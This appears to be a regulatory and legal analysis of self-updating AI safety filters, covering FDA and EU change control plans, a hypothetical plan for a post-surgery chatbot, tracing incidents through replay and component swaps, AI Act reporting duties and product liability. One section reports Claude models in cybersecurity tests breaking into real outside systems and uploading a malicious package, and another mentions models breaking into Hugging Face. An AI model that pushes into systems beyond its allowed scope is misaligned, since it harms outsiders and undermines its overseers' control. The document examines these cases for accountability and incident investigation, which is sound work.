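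The FDA published a discussion paper that month and took comments until October 19. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. According to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), the FDA is considering whether to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Before sale, a device would take standard tests and then show that it works in clinical conditions. After sale, its maker might repeat the standard tests periodically, have clinicians review samples of its output and watch for declining performance.

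The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, a consultant on device regulation, observes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. Lenz also points out that the current quality rules require new verification when a maker changes the design, whereas a generative device's performance can drift without any distinct change. A change control plan could help with deliberate updates, but such drift calls for monitoring.

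Some of that drift may come from another company. The law firm Katten reports in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* that device makers may need to monitor the general-purpose model their device relies on, as well as their own software. A maker that calls such a model through an API would want notice of every change to the laboratory's classifiers, but laboratories do not reliably give that notice.

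Another unsettled question is how to handle updates that an AI system helps select. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the discussion paper raises the question of how to evaluate a machine that supervises another, but not what evidence would justify an update that a machine selected. The same article proposes that makers document an independent clinical evaluation of any such change. That would rule out a system like Lattice, which checks its own updates.

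### Europe and Britain

In the EU, a medical device that uses AI will have to satisfy two laws with different tests for change. The maker assesses whether a change is "significant" under the Medical Device Regulation and whether it is a "substantial modification" under the AI Act. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the two concepts do not correspond directly.

The best-known European guidance on significant changes, MDCG 2020-3, covers only devices that makers may keep selling for a transitional period under certificates from before the current regulation. For other devices, makers manage changes mainly through their own quality systems and the notified body, the outside organisation that assesses the device. In 2025, the EU's device and AI authorities published joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6, on how device law and the AI Act apply together.

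According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, the cost of repeated assessments often leads makers to sell a fixed model rather than update it. That avoids unreviewed changes, but the model can become less accurate as patients and equipment change. The European Commission has proposed adding predetermined change control plans to the Medical Device Regulation. Makers would submit these plans with the original application, as in the United States. The article's main criticism is that a plan can include only changes the maker anticipates, and makers of innovative AI devices often cannot anticipate what changes they will make.

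A notified body would usually review such a plan, an outside check that the hypothetical hiring service lacks.

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) agreed five principles for change control plans with the FDA and Health Canada in 2023. MHRA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* says they are meant to keep the three countries' approaches aligned. The principles do not by themselves give a maker the right to change a device in Britain. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that US and British officials were still discussing better frameworks for generative AI products at a conference in October 2026.

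An international group of regulators, IMDRF, has since adopted much the same principles. Its *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), published on August 6, calls for plans that are limited to specific changes, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent to users and managed throughout the product's life. Pass marks should be "quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk, and clinically meaningful". The document is not legally binding, and some countries may not accept plans at all. A maker could therefore be free to install an update in the United States while it waits for permission in Germany, leaving patients with different versions of the same product.

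### A hypothetical plan for a clinical chatbot

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers questions from adults recovering at home from a hip or knee replacement. A filter reads each message and the chatbot's draft reply, then sends the reply, blocks it or passes the conversation to a nurse. It must alert a nurse to any message that describes a symptom on a fixed list, such as chest pain, fever or a swollen calf. Nurses mark the filter's mistakes, and an automatic process retrains it on their corrections.

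The table sets out a short plan for this filter. The figures are illustrative, and a real plan would be far longer.

| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retrain the filter to recognise more descriptions of the listed symptoms; move the referral threshold within a range the company has tested |
| Excluded changes | Alter the symptom list; add new operations, age groups or languages; allow advice on changing a dose; replace the chat model |
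| Limit on missed urgent messages | At most 20 in 3,000 test cases, and at most 4 in 500 for both patients over 75 and patients writing in a second language |
| Limit on needless referrals | At most 12 per cent of 2,000 routine test conversations |
| Limit on successful attacks | None of 300 newly written attempts may obtain instructions for a dangerous dose |
| Test set | Clinicians outside the company label the cases; a contractor holds them and replaces 500 of the urgent ones every three months |
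| Approver | The company's medical safety officer signs each version before patients receive it |
| Rollback | Restore the last approved configuration within an hour if a weekly check finds two or more missed urgent messages, if a missed message contributes to serious harm, or if referrals exceed 15 per cent for two days |

The first limit is meant to rule out a filter that misses 1 per cent of urgent messages. Such a filter would miss 30 of the 3,000 test cases on average, and would have less than a 4 per cent chance of missing 20 or fewer. But a filter that misses only 0.5 per cent would fail about one time in 12, so the company would sometimes hold back a safe version. The two smaller groups provide weaker evidence, because missing no more than 4 cases in 500 can rule out a miss rate of 2 per cent but not 1 per cent.

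The company would also run the original and current versions on the same cases, as the FDA recommends. Otherwise, the score might change because the contractor had replaced some cases with easier or harder ones, not because the filter had improved or worsened.

Each week, a nurse reads 1,000 randomly chosen conversations that the filter did not refer, to find urgent messages it missed. This check is necessary because nurses otherwise read the conversations the filter refers to them, so they can mark needless referrals but rarely see the urgent messages it misses. Retraining on their corrections alone would gradually make the filter refer fewer patients.

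Even that check is weak. If 2 per cent of messages are urgent and the filter misses 1 per cent of those, only about one conversation in 5,000 contains a missed emergency. The weekly sample would contain two or more by chance about once a year, so false alarms would be tolerably rare. If the filter started missing 10 per cent, the check would have roughly a 60 per cent chance of catching it in any given week. But if the rate only doubled to 2 per cent, the check would take about four months on average to trigger a rollback. The tests before release therefore have to catch most such faults.

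The safety officer's signature makes this a plan for manual changes, even though software does the retraining. The company could instead let any version that passed go straight into service, with the officer approving only the process and its limits. The FDA would consider such a plan, but it would probably want a narrower range of changes and stronger monitoring. As a compromise, the filter could become stricter automatically but need a signature before becoming more permissive. The limit on needless referrals would still have to apply, because a filter that sends everyone to a nurse delays care for the patients who need it most.

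The plan also makes the officer accountable for releasing each version and the company accountable for following the plan, while the FDA would have accepted the limits. If the laboratory replaced the chat model it supplies, the filter's plan would not cover the change, and the company would have to reassess the whole chatbot.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Much of the FDA's approach does not depend on medicine and would transfer easily to other safety filters. Any operator can set its pass marks before it sees the results, keep test cases out of the training process, compare each version with the original, and record which plan was in force.

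The biggest difficulty is deciding what counts as a correct answer. Whether a patient has a collapsed lung is a matter of fact, even if the clinicians reading the X-ray sometimes disagree, but whether a question about viruses is too dangerous to answer depends partly on policy. When Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier's rules in August 2026, it changed which decisions were correct. In the FDA's terms, this resembles the ventilator maker's switch to a different reference standard, which required a new application. A regulator can use a plan of this kind to approve better enforcement of a safety policy in advance, but the plan is poorly suited to changes in the policy itself.

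The FDA's approach to breakpoints suggests a partial solution, because it lets device makers plan in advance for changes to these criteria. A plan for a safety filter could similarly let a company adopt revisions to a list maintained by a public body, such as a list of dangerous pathogens. The company would then be accountable for applying the list correctly, and the public body for its contents. This would not work for subjects where no such body exists or where countries disagree.

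A medical device also has a narrow purpose. The recovery chatbot needs only a few thousand test cases because it serves only adults recovering from either of two operations. A filter on a general assistant might have to recognise 20 kinds of harm in 10 languages. Testing each combination of harm and language with 500 cases would take 100,000 cases, and the evidence for each combination would still be fairly weak.

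Even a large test set is less informative when opponents adapt. Diseases don't adapt to the software that detects them, and patients and scanners usually change slowly enough that last month's cases are a reasonable guide to next month's. But people trying to misuse a chatbot look for whatever the filter misses, and they can share a successful trick within hours. The difference is one of degree. Medical devices also face hackers, and the FDA asks makers how they will protect their data, but software seldom misreads an X-ray because someone tried to make it fail.

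These opponents also make it harder to list future changes. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) argues that regulators designed approval for a fixed product and that change control plans are the key to approving medical agents that keep learning. This is persuasive for gradual learning within a known task, but less so for attacks. A company cannot describe an attack that nobody has invented yet, so the objection to the European proposal is especially strong here.

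A company can describe in advance how it will respond to new attacks. The plan for the recovery chatbot could permit emergency rules that immediately block a newly discovered attack. These rules would have to make the filter only stricter and stay within the limit on referrals, and they would expire after 14 days unless the safety officer approved them. The company would have those two weeks to run the full tests. A pipeline as fast as Sangfor's could easily meet that deadline, but clinicians would need to label new cases just as quickly.

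A regulator must also be willing to enforce the plan. The recovery chatbot is an easy case because the FDA has authority over medical devices and can stop their sale. The operator of a general-purpose chatbot could write an equally strict plan for its filter, but in most countries no regulator would have to approve the limits, and the operator could change them whenever a release failed to meet them.

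## Tracing an incident to a version of the safeguard

A change control plan limits what an update may do, but a harmful update can pass every test in the plan. Somebody then has to establish which rules produced a decision and how those rules came into force. The investigation has five steps: preserve the configuration, identify the version that made the decision, replay the request, swap components one at a time, and trace the update that caused the decision to its data and approver.

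Suppose the screening service's filter is meant only to keep health details out of the recommendations. Recruiters accurately report several cases in which such details got through, but the automatic update based on their reports makes the filter block whole applications that mention a disability. A rejected applicant complains to the employer, and the employer contacts the software company.

### Preserving the configuration

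The company should copy everything before it repairs anything, because restoring an older filter may overwrite the evidence. The copy should include the filter's weights, rules and memory, the thresholds, the system prompt, the employer's settings, the model identifier, the logs, any settings that control randomness, and the corrections still waiting for the next update.

Memory is the easiest part to lose. If the filter updates nightly and the applicant complains after ten days, the current memory is not the one the filter used when it blocked the application. The company can recover the right one only if it had been saving each version. For a small filter, this takes little storage. A guard model the size of Sangfor's, with 1.7 billion parameters at two bytes each, takes up 3.4 gigabytes, so a year of daily copies would fit on one ordinary hard drive. Separate filters for 200 employers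 would need about 250 terabytes, unless the company stored only the differences between them.

Some components belong to other companies. The software company cannot copy the laboratory's classifiers, so it has to ask the laboratory to preserve them, preferably under a contract that already requires this. If the laboratory refuses, the software company can still test the filter in the later steps, but it cannot rule out that a change on the laboratory's side interacted with the filter.

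### Finding the version that made the decision

The date of a decision often does not identify the version of the safeguard in use. During a staged release, different filters may screen two people who apply to the same employer on the same morning. If each employer has its own policy, the investigator also needs to know whose policy applied and what settings that employer chose. The simplest solution is to log every component's version number with each decision, as Uber does for its written policies.

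If the company knows that the filter worked properly a month ago and works badly now, with 30 nightly updates in between, it can find the faulty update by testing the middle version, discarding the half of the sequence that cannot contain the fault, and repeating. Five tests are enough for 30 updates. The method assumes that the fault persisted once it appeared, and each test needs enough applications to distinguish a real change from random variation. A company that kept only weekly copies can narrow the search to one week, but not to one night. An unrelated change to the prompt or model during the month could make a harmless filter update look responsible, so the company has to check for those changes too.

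### Replaying the request

To replay a request, the investigator submits the original input to an isolated copy of the configuration. The input includes everything the system read, such as the CV, the job description and any web search results. The investigator should reuse the recorded search results, since the pages may have changed. The copy must be unable to send emails or change records, or the applicant might receive a second rejection.

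The replay should first reproduce the original block. Many models generate text partly at random, so one replay is weak evidence. If a configuration blocks an application one time in 20, a single replay will miss the block 95 per cent of the time, and the investigator needs 59 replays for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

If the block never reappears in the replay, the copy may be missing something, most often the memory as it was at the time of the incident. A replay under another employer's policy can be more misleading because its results may be consistent but wrong.

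### Swapping one component at a time

A successful replay shows that the configuration produces the block, but not which component is responsible. To find out, the company changes one component and keeps the rest the same. Pal and colleagues followed the same principle when they compared versions of Uber's filter on identical messages, so that any difference in the results came from the filter's configuration.

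The software company takes 400 stored applications, all received after the update, and runs them through two copies of the service that differ only in the filter. The old filter blocks 8 applications, and the new one blocks 36, including the same 8. The update therefore caused 28 of the blocks, affecting 7 per cent of the applications.

The number of decisions the update changed depends on the overlap between what the old and new filters blocked. If the new filter had passed the original 8 and blocked 36 others, the total would also have risen by 28, but the update would have changed 44 decisions.

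Random variation could account for some differences between the two runs, but if the two filters behaved identically, each application on which they disagreed would be equally likely to be blocked by either one. The chance that all 28 independent disagreements would go against the new filter would then be 1 in 2²⁸, or about one in 268 million.

A particular applicant may want to know more than the total. Suppose the new filter blocks her application in 18 of 20 replays and the old one in 1 of 20. Treating those shares as the true rates, the proportion of the new filter's blocks that would not have happened under the old one is at least

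(0.90 − 0.05) / 0.90 ≈ 94 per cent.

The comparison shows that the update caused the 28 blocks, but not that disability was the reason. The company can test this by deleting the mention of a disability from each of the 28 applications and running the new filter again. If 25 then pass, the mention caused those 25 blocks. The other three applications might contain a less direct clue, such as membership of a deaf football club, or the update might also have changed the filter in some way unrelated to disability.

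A block also does not prove that the applicant lost an interview. To estimate how many applicants did, the company would have to run the 28 applications through the version of the ranking model in use at the time and count how many it recommended. If employers have separate filters, the company would have to repeat the whole comparison for each filter.

Interactions make the result harder to interpret. In a variation on the example, the software company also edits the system prompt that week. It runs the same 400 applications through all four combinations:

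| Filter | System prompt | Applications blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 8 |
| New | Old | 12 |
| Old | New | 9 |
| New | New | 36 |

If every run blocks the original 8, the new filter alone adds four blocks and the new prompt alone adds one. At least 23 more blocks occur only with both changes. The people responsible for either change could truthfully say it did little harm when they tested it alone.

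Testing every combination of five changes would take 32 runs. Investigators can start with 12 runs by testing the old and new configurations unaltered, adding each change separately to the old one, and removing each change separately from the new one. This finds many interactions but misses some. Rules within one filter can also interact. Pal and colleagues warn that overlapping entries on the lists of permitted and forbidden requests give the guard model conflicting evidence.

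### If nobody kept the old filter

Without the old filter, the company knows only that the new one blocks 36 of the 400 applications. The update could be responsible for anywhere from none to all 36 of those blocks. The company couldn't work out the number from logs of the old filter's decisions, because that filter never processed these applications.

The company could compare the new block rate of 9 per cent with the rates in earlier months. A rise from 2 per cent would be suspicious, but the applicants may also have changed, for example because an employer had started advertising through a disability charity.

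It could still delete the mentions of disability and rerun the applications, since that test needs only the new filter. The test could prove that the new filter blocks people because they mention a disability, but not when the problem started, which update introduced it or whether the old filter did the same thing.

Rebuilding the old filter from saved training data may help, but training usually involves some randomness, and a model asked to rewrite a set of rules may word them differently each time. The company should therefore rebuild the filter several times. If five rebuilt filters each blocked between 6 and 11 of the 400 applications, all among the 36, the update probably caused about 25 to 30 blocks. That estimate would be much weaker evidence than a replay on the original filter.

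### From the update to its data and approver

Once the company has found the update, it can list the corrections that went into it, remove the suspect ones and run the update again. If the blocks disappear, those corrections contributed to the fault. If the update process is partly random, the company should run it several times with those corrections and several times without them.

This test can make too many people look responsible. In LiSA, a general rule needs five supporting reports to take effect. If a rule received exactly five, removing any one of them would have stopped it, so each of the five recruiters appears to have caused the rule.

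Chen and colleagues recommend identifying the step at which stored information took on a new role, instead of labelling the whole incident a memory fault or an attack. In the hiring case, recruiters supplied observations about particular applications, and the update turned those observations into an instruction to block. The company has to repair that step, because if it only deletes the rule, the next update may write it again from the same reports.

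Investigators may be unable to finish tracing the incident if the software merged several rules and discarded the originals. If the supplier pools corrections from many employers, the reports may have come from a firm the applicant never applied to, and the supplier may refuse to name it.

The record should also identify who approved the update. At Uber, that would be the reviewer who activated the policy. The record of an automatic update may contain only a time and a list of tests passed, so the investigator has to find out who approved the process, its limits and its tests. Who must pay for the harm is a separate question for liability law.

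### What the AI Act requires companies to record

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lives. The logs must help identify situations that could make the system a risk or lead to a substantial modification, and must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, so it does not expressly require a hiring service to log the version of its filter. But it is hard to see how a log could help identify a substantial modification without recording when the filter changed.

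*AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft standard that the European standards body CEN sent out for comment in May 2026, defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough to check that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. For a self-updating filter, the comparison would also have to include the changes the provider had planned for. CEN expects to publish the final standard in May 2027.

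*Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (European Union, 2024) requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 (European Union, 2024) sets the same minimum for deployers. The employer would therefore keep any logs it controls, such as a record of its own cut-offs, and the software company would keep the filter's logs.

Six months of retention may be too short in discrimination cases, because an applicant might discover the discrimination only much later, by comparing experiences with other people. Both articles call for a longer period if the system's purpose warrants it. CEN's draft would extend retention for irreversible harm until someone could identify and attribute the harm.

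None of these rules clearly requires a provider to keep a working copy of each old filter. The Act separately requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, including a description of relevant changes, but a description isn't enough to rerun 400 applications. Data protection law also limits how long companies may store the applications, which in this case contain information about disability. A company that wants to replay decisions needs a good reason to keep the applications, tight control over who can read them and a date for deleting them.

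### Reporting a serious incident

The European Union's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. These include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, if the system directly or indirectly caused them. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that a causal link between the system and the incident exists or is reasonably likely, and normally within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. If the software company's replay finds the 28 blocks on the third day, the company cannot wait until the fifteenth to report them. It can send an incomplete report and finish the investigation afterwards.

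The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would limit reports about fundamental rights to cases of significant, large-scale interference. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of ethnicity or gender, and excluding them because of disability is closely comparable. It is debatable whether 28 blocked applications at one employer meet that threshold, but the case for reporting would be much stronger if the same filter served hundreds of employers.

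The draft treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. Comparing the old and new filters shows almost exactly that. The draft also counts indirect causes, including cases where an employer considers only the applications an AI system has passed. It excludes incidents caused by users' unexpected errors, so the software company might try to blame the recruiters. That argument would be weak, because the company sold a filter designed to learn from recruiters' corrections and should have expected some of them to train it badly.

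An employer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, which the draft interprets as within 24 hours. If the employer cannot reach the provider, the reporting and investigation duties pass to the employer, which could then have to investigate a filter it cannot inspect. The draft would treat the provider as unreachable after another 24 hours without an answer.

The European Commission was due to issue guidance on serious AI incidents by August 2, 2025. Its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft on September 26 and invited comments until November 7. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed it as a draft in August 2026. Several lists in the draft end in placeholders, including the list of factors for deciding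 whether a provider has altered a system after an incident.

The 2026 amendments postponed the logging rules and the classification of high-risk systems, but kept August 2, 2026 as the starting date for the reporting duty in Article 73. Since that duty depends on the classification, it has little to apply to yet. Latvijas Banka gives December 2, 2027 as the date when the duty will apply to hiring systems and the other uses listed in Annex III.

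The Code of Practice for general-purpose models and California's SB 53 have their own deadlines:

| Rules | Who reports | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to the national authority | 2 days for a widespread infringement or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious incidents |
| Code of Practice | Signatory with a systemic-risk model, to the AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm |
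| SB 53 | Frontier developer, to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The two-day limit for widespread infringements could apply to the hiring service if the same unlawful blocking harmed applicants' collective interests in at least three EU countries at once. Two days is very little time for a full replay but should be enough to preserve the configuration and file an initial report.

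Under the Code, a signatory must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Its reports must cover the chain of events and, as far as the signatory knows them, the root cause and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented.

SB 53 defines critical safety incidents narrowly. They include catastrophic harm, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A filter that discriminated against disabled applicants would not qualify.

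Even the European rules may miss serious events. OpenAI told the AI Office about the July 2026 incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Uuk notes that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further details.

### Whether the filter may go on learning

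Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident it has reported must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes.

Read literally, this does not stop a filter from learning as usual, because a nightly update is not an investigation. The European Commission's draft is broader and would require notice of any change that could negatively affect the assessment of the incident. The factors it lists include software updates to the components involved, overwritten training data and modified decision-making algorithms, and one nightly update could involve all three.

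On the draft's reading, a provider would probably breach the rule if it reported the disability blocks but let the filter keep overwriting itself without telling the authority. The argument for a breach would be much weaker if the provider had first saved a complete copy of the filter, because further learning would then do little to hinder the investigation. The draft is not binding, and no court has interpreted the provision.

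The rule also doesn't cover the time before the report, because it applies "following the reporting of a serious incident". The provider may have up to 15 days to report, and a filter that updates every night could change 15 times in that time. A careful provider would therefore stop the updates, or at least save every version, as soon as it suspected a serious incident.

The software company should preserve the evidence and also take the harmful filter out of service, because Article 73 requires corrective action as well as an investigation. It can copy the configuration, tell the authority what it intends to do and then restore the old filter, all within a day. If the guardrail supplier controls the updates, the software company needs a contract that lets it stop them, because Article 73 places the duty on the software company as the provider.

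When one company makes both the model and the high-risk system, it will generally report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The official text of the European Union's 2026 amendments allows the AI Office to order such a company to keep all the data and documents needed to check its compliance. Such an order could cover old filters, but an order made after an incident cannot recover a version the company has already deleted.

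### The two Grok incidents

The Grok incidents of 2025 show how an investigation can proceed when people made the changes. An unreviewed edit on May 14 led the version of Grok that replies to posts on X to raise "white genocide" in unrelated answers. xAI said the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated the company's policies.

xAI explained the incident the next day, but did not name the person responsible or say exactly how long the altered prompt had been in service. Besides promising to publish its prompts, it said it would prevent employees from changing them without review and set up a monitoring team to work around the clock.

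The July fault lasted from late on July 7 until xAI disabled the bot the following afternoon. A code update had restored discarded instructions, including ones telling Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to worry about offending people who were "politically correct". The company said it had found the lines responsible by experimentally removing parts of the instructions, a version of the method of swapping one component at a time. It then deleted the old code and promised to publish the new prompt.

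News outlets also reported a separate change to the published prompt. A line added over the preceding weekend told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and xAI removed it on July 8. Outsiders could not separate the effects of the two changes because they had no copy of the full configuration to rerun.

These incidents show that a few lines of text can greatly change what a chatbot does. They are weak evidence of how often automatic updates go wrong, since people made both changes. Tracing an incident would probably be harder with a self-updating filter. xAI could look for a particular edit and read the added text, while a filter that retrains overnight may leave only a new set of weights. The July case is somewhat closer to an automatic update, because xAI says nobody intended to put those instructions back into use.

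### When the setting and the model both contribute

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, describes four cases with no single cause. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real systems belonging to outsiders. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

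Anthropic put only part of the blame on the misconfiguration. It also judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

The models could reach the outside systems only because of the faulty network setting, but a more cautious model might have stopped when it saw signs that those systems were real. Correcting the setting would prevent the same break-in, but the models would still be reckless if somebody made a similar mistake. The false statement about a simulation may also have contributed, so an investigator would want to test the models with and without it.

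That replay is harder than rerunning 400 job applications. Nobody can responsibly repeat the test against real companies, so the investigator has to build a convincing imitation of the outside network. If the model recognises the imitation, the investigator will learn little about how it behaves when the evidence shows that its surroundings are real.

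## How liability is divided among developer, supplier, deployer and user

In the hypothetical hiring case, recruiters' accurate reports led an automatic update to block applications mentioning a disability, and the replay traced 28 blocks to that update. No person wrote or approved the new rule. Some of the rejected applicants may have lost interviews, and somebody has to decide whether any of the companies owes them compensation. According to one philosophical argument, it is unfair to make anyone pay for behavior that a machine learned on its own.

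### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave its name to the argument that machines which learn undermine the traditional practice of holding the manufacturer or operator morally and legally responsible for what a machine does. Matthias argues that these people can no longer predict the machine's behaviour, even in principle, and so cannot be responsible or liable for it. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* says that the less people can control a technology or intervene in it, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible.

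Helen Nissenbaum described a different difficulty in 1996, the "problem of many hands". When many people contribute to a computer system, each may have done or known too little to deserve the blame for what it does. In the hiring case, the recruiters, the supplier's engineers and the software company's managers could each truthfully say their part was small.

The usual reply to Matthias is that somebody chose to let the system learn, set its limits and could have stopped it. The guardrail supplier could not have predicted the disability rule, but anyone who builds a filter that generalises from complaints can predict that it will sometimes generalise too far. Similarly, a dog's owner can know that the dog might bite a visitor without knowing which one.

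Whether a change leaves a gap in responsibility depends on who made it. When an xAI employee edited Grok's prompt in May 2025, there was no gap, because a person chose the words and could read them. The case did involve a mild problem of many hands, since other staff were responsible for the review process that failed to stop the edit.

When a machine drafts a change and a person approves it, as at Uber, the reviewer can be held accountable for the change if they had the time and the test results to judge it. A reviewer who had to approve 200 drafts in an eight-hour day would have less than two and a half minutes for each. An investigator would still know from the signature whom to ask, but it would be unfair to blame the reviewer and excuse the manager who set the workload.

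Matthias's argument is strongest for a fully automatic update, because nobody knew what the new rule would be. Even then, the reply covers most realistic failures, because a company that lets a filter learn without limits, tests or a way to restore the old version has been careless before the filter learns anything.

But suppose the supplier set sensible limits, tested each version for bias against disabled applicants and restored the old filter within hours of the first complaint. A few people might still lose interviews, and Matthias would be right that nobody deserves blame. Someone could still be liable, because the law can make a company pay for harm without proof that it did anything wrong. Lawyers call this strict liability, and European countries have applied it to defective goods for decades.

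### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) extends strict liability to software. Lawyers used to dispute whether software was a product (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 directive. In May, the EU corrected the original date of December 9, which would have left products launched that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones.

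Under the new directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property that people use only for work and data that they use for work. Only individuals, not companies, can claim.

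The hypothetical recovery chatbot for hip and knee patients is a better example than the hiring service because its mistakes can injure people. Suppose an automatic update makes its filter treat complaints of a "tight" calf as routine. A patient reports a tight calf, no nurse sees the message, and a blood clot travels to the patient's lung.

The preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product even when people use it over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. The company therefore cannot argue that it sold a service and not a product. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for its defects.

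The preamble also excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book. A policy running inside a filter is probably still part of the product, even if the same text on a web page would not be, because the directive's definition of a component includes intangible items. A company might nevertheless argue that a system prompt or a written policy is only information.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including how any ability to keep learning affects the product. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. The EU has in effect rejected Matthias's legal conclusion but left the moral one open.

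The court must also consider whether a product made to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so. A safety filter fits this description well. A missed message is not always a defect, because the public is not entitled to expect perfection. Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. This is sensible, since companies might otherwise put off improving their filters. A notice that the chatbot "may miss urgent symptoms" would not protect the company if the filter was less safe than people could expect.

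### Defects that arise after the sale

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. The new directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, and the cause was within the manufacturer's control. The chatbot's maker therefore cannot avoid liability by proving that the filter worked at launch.

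A manufacturer has control, in the broad sense used here, if it makes a change itself, authorises or consents to somebody else's change, or can still supply updates. A company that agrees to a guardrail supplier's nightly updates has consented to them, even if it never looks at one. But a manufacturer does not consent to a change merely by making it technically possible. If a hospital used an open settings page to replace the chatbot's filter with its own, the chatbot's maker might not be liable for the new filter.

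The hospital might be liable instead. A party that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. It can escape liability by proving that the damage relates to a part it did not change. CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for junior shop jobs, adds attendance records and performance reviews to judge existing staff for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the vendor had not assessed the changes.

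The directive takes its definition of substantial modification from product safety law where that law has one, which presumably includes the AI Act for high-risk systems. In that case, changes from learning that the provider planned for under Article 43(4) of the AI Act would not be substantial. Planning for them can spare the provider a new conformity assessment, but it would still be liable for a defect in what the filter learned, because the directive lists software within the provider's control separately from substantial modification.

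If continuous learning substantially modifies an AI system, the modified system counts as a new product from the moment of the change, and a new ten-year period for bringing claims begins. By the same logic, a chatbot first sold in 2025 could move from the 1985 rules to the new ones because of what its filter learned in 2027. The directive does not state this last consequence explicitly, so a court would have to confirm it.

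One remaining defence, the development-risk defence, frees a manufacturer from liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, not what the company knew. The defence could therefore succeed only if no known test would have found the problem. A few hundred test messages in patients' everyday language would probably have exposed the "tight calf" fault, so the defence would fail.

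The manufacturer also remains fully liable if a third party helped cause the harm, for example by flooding the filter with false corrections. A court may reduce the compensation only for the fault of the injured person or someone they are responsible for.

### Evidence and presumptions

A patient cannot inspect a filter, so once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the directive requires the court to order the defendant, here the filter's maker, to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and it must protect trade secrets. The defendant may have to compile new documents, such as a list of which filter version handled each of the patient's messages.

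The court then applies a set of presumptions, each of which the defendant can try to rebut:

| If the claimant can point to | The court presumes |
|---|---|
| A defendant that failed to disclose the required evidence | A defect |
| A breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use | A defect |
| A proven defect, and damage of a kind that typically follows from it | That the defect caused the damage |
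| Excessive difficulty of proof despite disclosure, and a likely defect or causal link | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption matters most for AI. The claimant does not have to explain how the system works or why that makes the case hard to prove.

The disclosure duty applies only to evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A company that overwrote last month's filter cannot hand it over, so deleting old versions might look safer than keeping them. The presumption for excessive difficulty reduces that advantage, as does a passage in the preamble under which courts should presume a defect if a product lacks legally required logging. But the AI Act's logging rules do not apply to high-risk systems yet, so claimants cannot rely on them.

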